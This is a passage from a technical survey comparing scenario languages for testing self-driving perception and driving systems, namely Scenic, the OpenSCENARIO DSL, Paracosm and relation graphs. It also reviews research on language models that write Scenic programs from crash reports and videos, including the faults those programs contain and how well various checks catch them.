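In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used a contract in reverse while a simulated car was driving. Their software worked out which true states could have produced each estimate, then acted on the most dangerous one. The original car had violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, in which the calculated sets did not contain the true state. Their method also relies on experts to name the environmental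 factors that matter, so a contract learned from images of rain and fog may not hold when the sun is low.

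## How other scenario languages differ from Scenic

Engineers sort scenarios by how much they leave unspecified. A concrete scenario fixes every value. A logical scenario gives ranges for some values, with or without probabilities. An abstract scenario states relations and events, such as "the truck overtakes the car and then brakes", and software has to find movements that match them.

Researchers disagree about how to classify Scenic. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) lists it among the languages for abstract scenarios because its requirements are declarative. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi et al., 2026) calls it operational, meaning that the user has to spell out how a scenario runs. Each description fits part of the language, since users only state relations for a still scene and let Scenic find the positions,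 but write the behaviours of moving objects step by step.

### The OpenSCENARIO DSL

ASAM publishes two scenario standards under the name OpenSCENARIO. The XML format suits exact trajectories and rules such as "brake when the gap falls below 10 metres". The domain-specific language (DSL) is for abstract scenarios and developed partly from the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), which the test software company Foretellix released at about the same time as Scenic. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the industry's interest in such languages led to the DSL standard in 2022. The current version, 2.2.0, dates from 19 March 2026, and ASAM (2026) lists BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Tencent and Volvo among the companies that wrote it.

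A DSL scenario defines a set of traces, each a complete record of what every object did from start to finish. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* specifies which traces a scenario accepts but leaves the choice among them to the tool, so one tool may produce a single trace and another a wide variety. A Scenic program also defines how probable each outcome is.

Probabilities are optional in the DSL. ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) states that the language has no built-in distribution function, but that users can call one written in another programming language. ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to declare normal, uniform and Poisson distributions as external C++ functions. The scenario file contains only the function's name and inputs, so a company that shares the file must also share the C++ code. Scenic has common distributions built in, including a normal distribution cut off at chosen limits.

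The two languages also handle time differently. In one of ASAM's examples, a vehicle starts at 0 km/h, reaches 10 km/h at the end of the first phase, and then drives at 10 to 15 km/h, with the whole sequence lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The first phase constrains the speed only at its start and end, so the vehicle may exceed 10 km/h or reverse in between. A Scenic behaviour would normally accelerate the vehicle in one particular way. The DSL therefore covers more ways of driving with less code, but the tool chooses which ones the system under test encounters.

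### The same scene in both languages

In this scene, a van parked at the curb partly hides a pedestrian who is about to cross in the rain. The Scenic version, without the line that selects the map, is:

```
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
param weather = Uniform('SoftRainNoon', 'HardRainNoon')
spot = new OrientedPoint on curb
van = new Car left of spot by 0.25,
    with blueprint 'vehicle.volkswagen.t2'
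ego = new Car behind (back left of van) by Range(10, 20)
ped = new Pedestrian ahead of (front left of van) by Range(0.5, 1.5),
    facing 90 deg relative to van,
    with regionContainedIn everywhere
require ego can see ped
```

The OpenSCENARIO DSL version is:

```
import osc.standard
scenario hidden_pedestrian:
    env: environment
    ego: vehicle
    ped: person
    van: vehicle with:
        keep(it.model == "vehicle.volkswagen.t2")
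    do parallel(duration: 1s):
        env.rain(intensity: [2mmph..20mmph])
        van.drive() with:
            keep_position()
            lateral(distance: 0.25m, measure_by: right_to_right)
        ego.drive() with:
            keep_position()
            position(distance: [10m..20m], behind: van)
            lateral(distance: 0m, side_of: van, side: left,
                    measure_by: center_to_left)
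        ped.walk() with:
            keep_position()
            position(distance: [0.5m..1.5m], ahead_of: van)
            lateral(distance: 0m, side_of: van, side: left,
                    measure_by: center_to_left)
            yaw(angle: 90deg)
```

For rain, Scenic picks one of two CARLA weather presets, each with probability 1/2. The DSL gives the rain's intensity in millimetres per hour, which doesn't depend on the simulator, but the tool may choose any value from 2 to 20.

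**Road.** In Scenic, `spot` is a random point on any curb of the loaded map. The DSL version has no equivalent line, so the tool can use any road where the other constraints fit.

The Scenic program leaves a 25-centimetre gap between the van and the curb, while the DSL program measures the same gap from the edge of the lane. The two positions match only where the lane reaches the curb. Both programs use CARLA's name for the van model, so they would need a different name in another simulator.

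Scenic centres the camera car and the pedestrian on the line through two corners of the van, `back left of van` and `front left of van`. On a straight road, the camera points along the van's left side, so the van hides about half of the pedestrian at any distance. In the DSL, `center_to_left` with a distance of zero puts both on this line too.

The distances along the road are less certain. In Scenic, `ahead of` and `behind` leave the stated gap between the van and the other object. ASAM's *8.9 Movement modifiers*, in version 2.0 of the standard, lists ten ways to measure a sideways distance, such as from the left side of one vehicle to the right side of another, but doesn't define the end points of a distance along the road. The question of whether that distance runs from centre to centre appears in a comment in one of the sample scenarios in ASAM's *Annex A*. If a tool measures it that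 way, the pedestrian in this program stands inside the van unless the programmer adds half of each object's length to the distance.

Both programs turn the pedestrian 90 degrees toward the road, but Scenic measures the angle from the van and the DSL measures it from the lane.

`regionContainedIn everywhere` switches off a Scenic library rule that keeps pedestrians on sidewalks and crossings. The last Scenic line discards scenes in which the pedestrian is completely hidden, for example on a bend. The DSL version has no equivalent line, but an author could write a visibility check in another language and call it from the scenario.

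**Time.** A DSL scenario always describes a period of time, so the still scene becomes one second in which `keep_position()` holds everything in place.

The most important difference for testing is what a range means. In Scenic, `Range(10, 20)` makes all distances from 10 to 20 metres equally likely, while `[10m..20m]` in the DSL only permits them. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 90% of images up to 15 metres and in 70% beyond that. The Scenic images would give a recall of about 80%. A DSL tool that always chose 10 metres would still comply with the standard, but its images would give a recall of 90%.

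### Open-source tools for the DSL

Commercial tools can run DSL scenarios, but open-source support is recent. Bartocci and colleagues believe that RoadLogic is the first open-source tool to generate simulations automatically from DSL descriptions. In their example, one car overtakes another. It starts 10 to 20 metres behind, moves into the left lane, passes, and returns to the original lane 5 to 10 metres ahead. RoadLogic turns this description into a simulation as follows:

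1. It converts the scenario into a state machine whose transitions carry the constraints.
2. A logic solver finds a rough plan of manoeuvres that satisfies them.
3. A motion planner turns the plan into realistic driving in CommonRoad, a simulation framework for testing motion planners.
4. A monitor checks the finished simulation against the scenario and keeps it only if it complies.

The whole process takes minutes. Scenic's temporal requirements do the same job as step 4, but Scenic has no counterpart to step 2. If the behaviours in a Scenic program rarely produce a successful overtaking manoeuvre, Scenic discards most of the simulations. But RoadLogic is of little use for testing a detector because it outputs vehicle movements, not camera images.

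*Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) presents a compiler for CARLA, a simulator that renders images. The compiler translates a scenario directly into CARLA commands without a solver. In the published example, a truck overtakes the test car, cuts in and brakes. All the distances and speeds are fixed or calculated from fixed values, so the example doesn't show how the compiler would choose a value from a range. Gamage and Gamage list random weather and right-of-way rules at intersections among the planned features.

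Their example also shows how two tools could run the same file differently. The test car drives at a steady speed until the truck is close, then changes lanes. The code puts the driving and the wait for the truck under `one_of`, and the compiler ends this phase when the wait is over. In version 2.0 of the standard, `one_of` requires only that at least one alternative hold. Steady driving alone would satisfy it, so another tool could start the lane change while the truck is still far away.

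### Paracosm and test coverage

In *Paracosm* (2019), a language by Majumdar and colleagues, each road user is a reactive object, a piece of code that responds to what happens around it. The programmer describes the layout and behaviour and marks some values as test parameters, which can be discrete, such as the number of lanes, or continuous, such as light intensity. Because light can be a parameter, Paracosm can be used to test a camera system as well as driving decisions.

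Paracosm chooses its tests to cover the parameters evenly. For discrete parameters, it uses k-wise coverage, which means every combination of values of any k parameters occurs in at least one test. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pair. For continuous parameters, it aims for low dispersion, so that no large part of the range stays untested. VerifAI's Halton sampler serves the same purpose for Scenic programs.

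Pairwise coverage helps with rare combinations of conditions. If a Scenic program makes 5% of its scenes rainy and, independently, puts a child in 5% of them, only 1 scene in 400 has both. A test set with pairwise coverage always includes this pair. But the share of its tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in real conditions, because the tests don't follow the distribution of those conditions. Such a set can also miss failures that need three conditions at once.

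### Scenes as graphs of relations

The language Babikian and colleagues designed for their search method represents a scene as a graph, with vehicles as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Each relation is true, false, unknown or contradictory. Before the search begins, rules derive what follows from the user's statements. For example, if A is close to B, then B is close to A and can't be far from it. If the user then writes that B is far from A, the rules mark the relation as contradictory. Scenic would accept an equivalent pair of requirements and sample scenes until it reached its limit on attempts.

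A graph also makes coverage easy to count, because an engineer can list which combinations of relations a set of tests contains. However, the language has no probabilities and describes only the starting scene. It would also need an extension to express that the van blocks the car's view of the pedestrian, because this relation involves three objects and the published version allows only relations between two. Babikian and colleagues mention this kind of relation as a possible addition.

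| Question | Scenic | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Relation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Part of every program | Optional, through external functions | None |
| Constraints across objects | Any condition on the scene | On values, positions and phases | Relations between two objects |
| Geometry | Regions, directions, exact shapes and lines of sight | Mainly distances along and across a road | Words such as "ahead" and "close" |
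| Time | Behaviours and temporal requirements | Phases in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives | Starting scene only |
| Simulators | CARLA, MetaDrive, X-Plane and others | Commercial tools; CARLA and CommonRoad through research software | Supplies starting positions for a simulator |
| Main use | Images and driving tests | Driving tests | Starting scenes for driving tests |

### Evidence from use

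There are published industrial studies of Scenic with results, including the TaxiNet tests and the California track tests that Fremont and colleagues ran using the Apollo driving platform. For the OpenSCENARIO standards, the public evidence is mostly about adoption. Neurohr and colleagues mention a car manufacturer that used the XML format to write scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, based on a United Nations regulation. The long list of companies behind the DSL shows that the industry wants a common language, but it isn't evidence of how well the language works.

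*VAST* connects Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system, and AWSIM, a simulator built for Autoware. Scenic reads road maps in the OpenDRIVE format, but Autoware and AWSIM use Lanelet2, so the researchers had to write a converter that rebuilds the roads, sidewalks, crossings and traffic directions for Scenic. They also had to add a Scenic interpreter because Autoware's existing test software accepted only OpenSCENARIO XML. In each time step, the simulator waits for Scenic's instructions before advancing.

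In the first experiment, another car approached a blind intersection. Dangerously close encounters occurred in 10 of 25 runs when Scenic placed that car anywhere on the approach road, and in 20 of 25 when it placed the car near the intersection and released it as the test car arrived. The cars in the second group also drove faster, averaging 11.5 metres per second compared with 7.5, which may account for part of the difference. Scenic generated the scenes in both groups, so the experiment supports careful placement but doesn't compare Scenic with another language.

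The second experiment made better use of a defined distribution. The researchers ran 50 scenes with only the car's own sensors and 50 from the same distribution with roadside data added. The collision rate fell from 78% to 40%. This is probably a best case, because the roadside data gave the exact positions of all road users without delay.

The choice of language had little effect on computing time. Scenic took less than 0.1 seconds to sample a scene with up to 16 other vehicles, while simulations took 103 to 155 seconds on average.

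Nobody appears to have measured how much effort the languages take to learn and use. Gamage and Gamage estimate 150 to 300 lines for a scenario in OpenSCENARIO XML and 20 to 50 in the DSL, but they give no measurements and don't include Scenic. The VAST researchers consider Scenic more readable and easier to learn because it is based on Python, but they didn't test this either. A useful experiment would measure how long engineers with similar experience take to write the same set of scenarios in each language, and how many mistakes they make.

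### A standard or a defined distribution

The main argument for the DSL is that it lets companies exchange scenarios. A supplier can send a scenario to a carmaker that uses different software, and both can reuse it on a test track. The language also has built-in ways to define performance measures and test coverage, which large companies need when they manage thousands of scenarios. An author can describe a road in general terms, such as "at least two lanes", and run the scenario on any map that has a matching road.

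Two tools can produce different results from the same scenario file because they may select different values from the same range, measure distances differently or support different parts of the language. Better tools and a more precise standard could fix the differences in measurement and language support. ASAM deliberately leaves the selection of values open so that each user can choose traces for their own purpose.

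For perception tests, that freedom is a serious drawback, because a failure rate and its statistical bound require a fixed distribution. Scenic provides one, and its concise geometric syntax is well suited to describing the occlusions and odd angles that make detection hard. However, Scenic users must do the kind of integration work that VAST required, and they depend on a language that no standards body maintains.

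A team can use Scenic together with another scenario language. For example, an engineer could sample 1,000 scenes from a Scenic program and save each one as a concrete scenario in OpenSCENARIO XML. A partner could then run the same scenes without installing Scenic, and the usual bounds would still apply to the results. The partner would need the original program only to draw new scenes or change the distribution.

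## Scenario programs written by language models

Few engineers know a scenario language, but crash reports, traffic rules and operating-domain documents already describe many situations worth testing. California requires companies to report every crash that involves one of their self-driving cars. For *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) collected more than 500 of these reports and built ScenicNL, a system that turns them into Scenic programs. ScenicNL takes about two minutes per program, whereas Waymo had paid a team of experts to reconstruct 72 crashes in simulation.

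Large language models write Python well because their training data contains so much of it, but Scenic is much rarer. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found fewer than 30 public example programs. When they gave models only a crash description, about 1% of the programs were valid. A common remedy is to put examples in the prompt, as *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) did with GPT-4.

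Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) found that language models often called functions that don't exist in Scenic, so for *ChatScene* they had GPT-4 write short pieces of code in advance and corrected them by hand. For a new description, ChatScene retrieves one piece each for the behaviour, the road and the starting positions, then joins them. It can build only scenes that its collection covers. ScenicNL writes new code instead and uses error messages to repair it.

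### From a sentence to a rendered scene

Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, combine retrieval with new code. One description in their benchmark concerns a pedestrian on a multi-lane road, hit by a driver who was watching for other vehicles. Chat2Scenic would process it like this:

1. **Extract the facts.** A language model sorts the text into the road layout, the ego car's behaviour, the other road users, and restrictions such as starting conditions. It writes one sentence for each, and the user can correct them in a chat before any code exists.
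2. **Choose the general settings.** The model looks for a map, weather and vehicle type in the text and rates its confidence in each. If a setting is missing or the confidence is below 0.6, the system uses a default. This description doesn't mention the weather, so every scene takes place at noon under a clear sky.
3. **Retrieve examples.** For each sentence from step 1, the system finds the three most similar pieces of code in a collection taken from official Scenic programs. For the pedestrian, one might be code for someone who starts to cross when a car approaches.
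4. **Draft the program.** The model writes the code for the road, then the ego car, then each other road user, and finally the restrictions. At each stage it sees the code so far, so the pedestrian's code can refer to the road by the right name.
5. **Render the scene.** Scenic samples a scene from the finished program, and CARLA runs and renders it.

ScenicNL, unlike Chat2Scenic, sends error messages back to the language model. In one draft, the model wrote `TRUCK_MODEL = vehicle.carlamotors.carlacola` without quotation marks. Scenic read `vehicle` as a variable name and reported that it was undefined. ScenicNL returned this message to the model with the code, and the model added the quotation marks. ScenicNL checks each part of a program in this way, then runs the whole program and returns any further errors.

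### Programs that compile, run and match the text

A program compiles if Scenic accepts its syntax, and runs if it produces a simulation. It can do both without the simulation matching the text. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) point out that even a file containing only comments compiles. They also cite Xu, who trained a small model on Scenic code. Of the programs it wrote, 99.9% compiled but only 58.7% ran.

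Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models on 30 descriptions. Eleven researchers with automotive experience then judged the simulations from five of the models. The percentages below are for each model's best prompt.

| Model | Compiled | Produced a simulation | Match with the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 70% | Mostly minor flaws |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 83% | 77% | High quality at all levels of difficulty |
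| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 90% | 83% | Key elements often missing |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 53% | Close |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | Good, but mostly simple static scenes |

The smallest model in this table had the highest share of programs that compiled and the highest share that ran, but its simulations often differed from the text. The experts instead ranked GPT-4o first among the models, with a score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the human-checked reference programs. The larger Qwen model, which can run on an engineer's own computer, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score.

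Examples mattered more than model size. None of GPT-4o's programs compiled without examples, 37% compiled with three fixed examples, and 67% compiled with three examples retrieved for their similarity to the description. The last figure may overstate how well retrieval works on new text, because the test programs and the examples came from the same collections.

Gao and colleagues used more demanding texts, 123 descriptions from United Nations regulations, US crash data and a public driving competition. Their "compilation rate" is the share of programs that ran in CARLA, and they give no separate figure for syntax. A human evaluator then compared each running scenario with its description, layer by layer: road, traffic signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects, and weather and time. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash as the researchers added material to the prompt.

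| Prompt | Programs that ran | Match, among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0% | – |
| Plus syntax rules | 12% | 70% |
| Plus fixed examples | 47% | 69% |
| Plus reasoning steps | 54% | 72% |
| Plus retrieved code | 76% | 76% |
| Plus retrieved documentation | 57% | 73% |

The additions helped the model write code that runs, but had little effect on how well the running programs matched the text. Multiplying the two shares for the best prompt gives an overall score of 58%. The road matched in 91% of cases and the weather and time in 96%, but moving and stationary objects in only 58%. The objects are the hardest part to describe in code and usually the reason for the test. *ScenicRules* reports similar errors in programs a model wrote from collision reports, mainly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours.

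With the same model and descriptions, 30% of ChatScene's programs ran, compared with 16% for the method of Bauerfeind and colleagues. Part of Chat2Scenic's lead may come from choosing the best of twelve prompts on the same 123 descriptions. Match rates are also hard to compare when few programs run. For example, one open model had a match rate of 100%, but only one of its programs ran.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) avoids most syntax errors by not letting the language model write Scenic. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report and its sketch, then fills in a form with fixed categories for the weather, road, vehicles and broken traffic rules. Ordinary software inserts the entries into a Scenic template. On 50 crashes, the model's entries matched a human's in 97% of cases for vehicles, 98% for broken rules, and 100% for the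 road and for the weather and time.

Safa and colleagues don't report how often the programs compile or run. Two people compared 20 simulated scenes with the original reports. For the two kinds of road with the best results, they rated more than 80% of the scenes a full match. The researchers had selected the 20 scenes from thousands of random variations, so the ratings don't measure how often a randomly chosen variation matches its report.

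All these experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. A current coding agent that can run Scenic would probably fix most of the errors that stop a program from running, since each produces a message the agent can act on. But it would get no error message if the program ran and sampled scenes from the wrong distribution.

### Valid programs with the wrong distribution

Suppose a report describes a pedestrian who steps into the road "in heavy rain at dusk". The form that Safa and colleagues use offers "rainy" but no degrees of rain, and only "daytime" or "nighttime". Their software converts these to 12:00 and 22:00, so no scene takes place at dusk. A model that writes its own code could come closer and still produce this:

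```
rain = 80
sun = 2
```

Here `rain` is the intensity in percent and `sun` is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees. Further lines pass both values to the simulator. Both values fit the text, but the text covers many others, and a better translation would be:

```
rain = Range(60, 100)
sun = Range(-5, 5)
```

If a detector has a recall of 90% when the sun is up and 50% when it is down, its recall is 70% over the scenes from the program with ranges, but 90% over those from the program with fixed values.

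Most of the published checks would miss this fault:

- **Compiling and running.** Both programs pass.
- **Similarity to a reference program.** Bauerfeind and colleagues recommend counting the characters that separate the generated code from a correct version. Changing the two fixed values into ranges takes 25 edits, so in a program of 1,000 characters the similarity would be 97.5%. Their measure ranked whole models fairly well but was only weakly correlated with expert ratings of individual programs.
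- **Comparison of extracted facts.** In the study by Safa and colleagues, the human filled in the same form as the model. If both chose "rainy" and "nighttime", the entry would count as correct.
- **Inspection of rendered scenes.** The evaluation by Gao and colleagues would catch a scene set at noon. A scene with the fixed values would pass because it does show heavy rain at dusk.
- **Ratings of the code.** Elmaaroufi and colleagues asked Scenic experts to rate how fully each program used the language's features. Someone looking for distributions would probably notice the fixed values, so this is the most promising check. But `Range(0, 100)` uses the same feature as `Range(60, 100)` and would deserve the same credit, although it includes dry weather.

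Searching real recordings could also expose the fault. With Kim and colleagues' algorithm, the fixed program would match almost no recordings, because few would have exactly those values. The search requires a dataset that records the rain and the sun's height, and few do. Counting the values in unrendered samples is easier and immediately reveals any value that never changes, but someone still has to decide what "heavy" means.

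A model can also choose a poor distribution for a value that the text leaves out. ScenicNL prompts the model to play three crash experts who discuss the missing details and agree on a distribution. For one collision, this produced a bicycle speed of `Normal(10, 1)`. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so about 95% of the cyclists would ride at 29 to 43 km/h, which is fast for a city street. ScenicNL scored 90% for syntax and 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, but neither score measures whether such numbers are realistic.

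Other systems use rules to fill in details missing from a report. When a report doesn't give the other vehicle's direction, Safa and colleagues' software assumes the vehicle is oncoming, because they consider this the most dangerous case. This assumption is reasonable when searching for failures, but it makes head-on encounters too common for estimating everyday risk.

ChatScene deliberately changes the distributions it samples from. After every ten simulations, it narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the average of the values that led to collisions. If those values are normally distributed, this excludes about a third of them. ChatScene then keeps only the worst scenes. Driving agents crashed in 83% of these, compared with 68% for the best rival method. This shows that ChatScene is good at finding difficult scenes, but because the search is guided, the 83% does not estimate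 a failure rate.

### Whether human review catches these faults

Supporters of scenario programs argue that people can review a model's assumptions because the code is short and readable. An engineer can check whether the sun's height varies by reading one line. Critics argue that reviewers tend to approve code that looks plausible, such as `sun = 2` for "dusk".

The history of ChatScene's code offers some evidence for both views. Zhang and colleagues corrected every piece of code by hand, checking whether it compiled and worked with the relevant type of road user. Bauerfeind and colleagues later found that the published code often didn't match its descriptions, and they repaired the mismatches in the 40 programs they adopted. Careful readers can find such faults, but a review that concentrates on whether code works can miss many of them. Some of the mismatches may have arisen when the software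 joined pieces that were correct on their own.

Watching a simulation is a poor substitute for reading the code, because a single video can't show whether a value was fixed or came from a range. Only five of the 11 experts who rated the models for Bauerfeind and colleagues had used Scenic before, so the others probably relied mainly on the videos.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers miss a wrong distribution. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers a set of programs, some with deliberate faults such as a fixed value or a range that is too wide, and counting how many faults they find. Half of the engineers could also receive a summary of 1,000 sampled scenes and a list of the values that did not come from the text. If that half found many more faults, reading the code alone would not be enough.

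Safa and colleagues have the model check each entry it made in the form against the crash report and sketch. This can remove unsupported details, but it can't restore a distinction that the form has no category for. Model-written proofs are easier to trust than model-written scenario programs because Lean checks them against an exact statement. The intended distribution of a scenario program is usually stated only in the text, which is vague.

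### Inferring programs from images and video

A video shows positions and speeds that a crash report often omits. *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations* (2024) presents ScriptGPT, a version of GPT-4o prompted with pairs of simulated videos and their Scenic programs. It turns a dashcam video of a crash into a program that recreates the event in CARLA. A second version of GPT-4o lists features of the videos, such as the road type, so that software can compare the real crash with the simulated one and request changes. According to Bauerfeind and colleagues, the method produced successful simulations for 64% of 50 videos, and refinement took about a minute and a half per scenario. They also describe Road2Code, which tracks the vehicles in a video before writing the program but so far handles only one class of vehicle.

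One video can't determine a distribution. If a car follows another at 12 metres, the programs `Range(10, 14)` and `Range(5, 50)` could both have produced that distance. The density at 12 metres is 1/4 for the narrow range and 1/45 for the wide one, so a method that maximizes the likelihood of the video would select the narrow range. An even narrower range would fit better, and the method would end up with a fixed distance of 12 metres. Estimating the range requires either many recordings of similar situations or an assumption about how much those situations vary.

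Several recent systems reconstruct a recorded event without generalizing from it. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive in CARLA, where the car can repeat its original path or follow the commands of a driving model. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs roadworks in three dimensions from dashcam videos in 17 US cities. An engineer could measure the spacing of traffic cones in many such scenes and use the measurements to set the ranges in a Scenic program.

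An engineer who needs enough examples of one situation first has to find them in a large body of video. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) notes that general vision-language models have done poorly at this task. In another approach, a language model writes a new search program for each request, but the code can differ from one run to the next and nobody checks it before it runs. If the search program misses scenes at night, for example, a Scenic program fitted to the results will generate too few night scenes, even if its author reads every line of the Scenic code.
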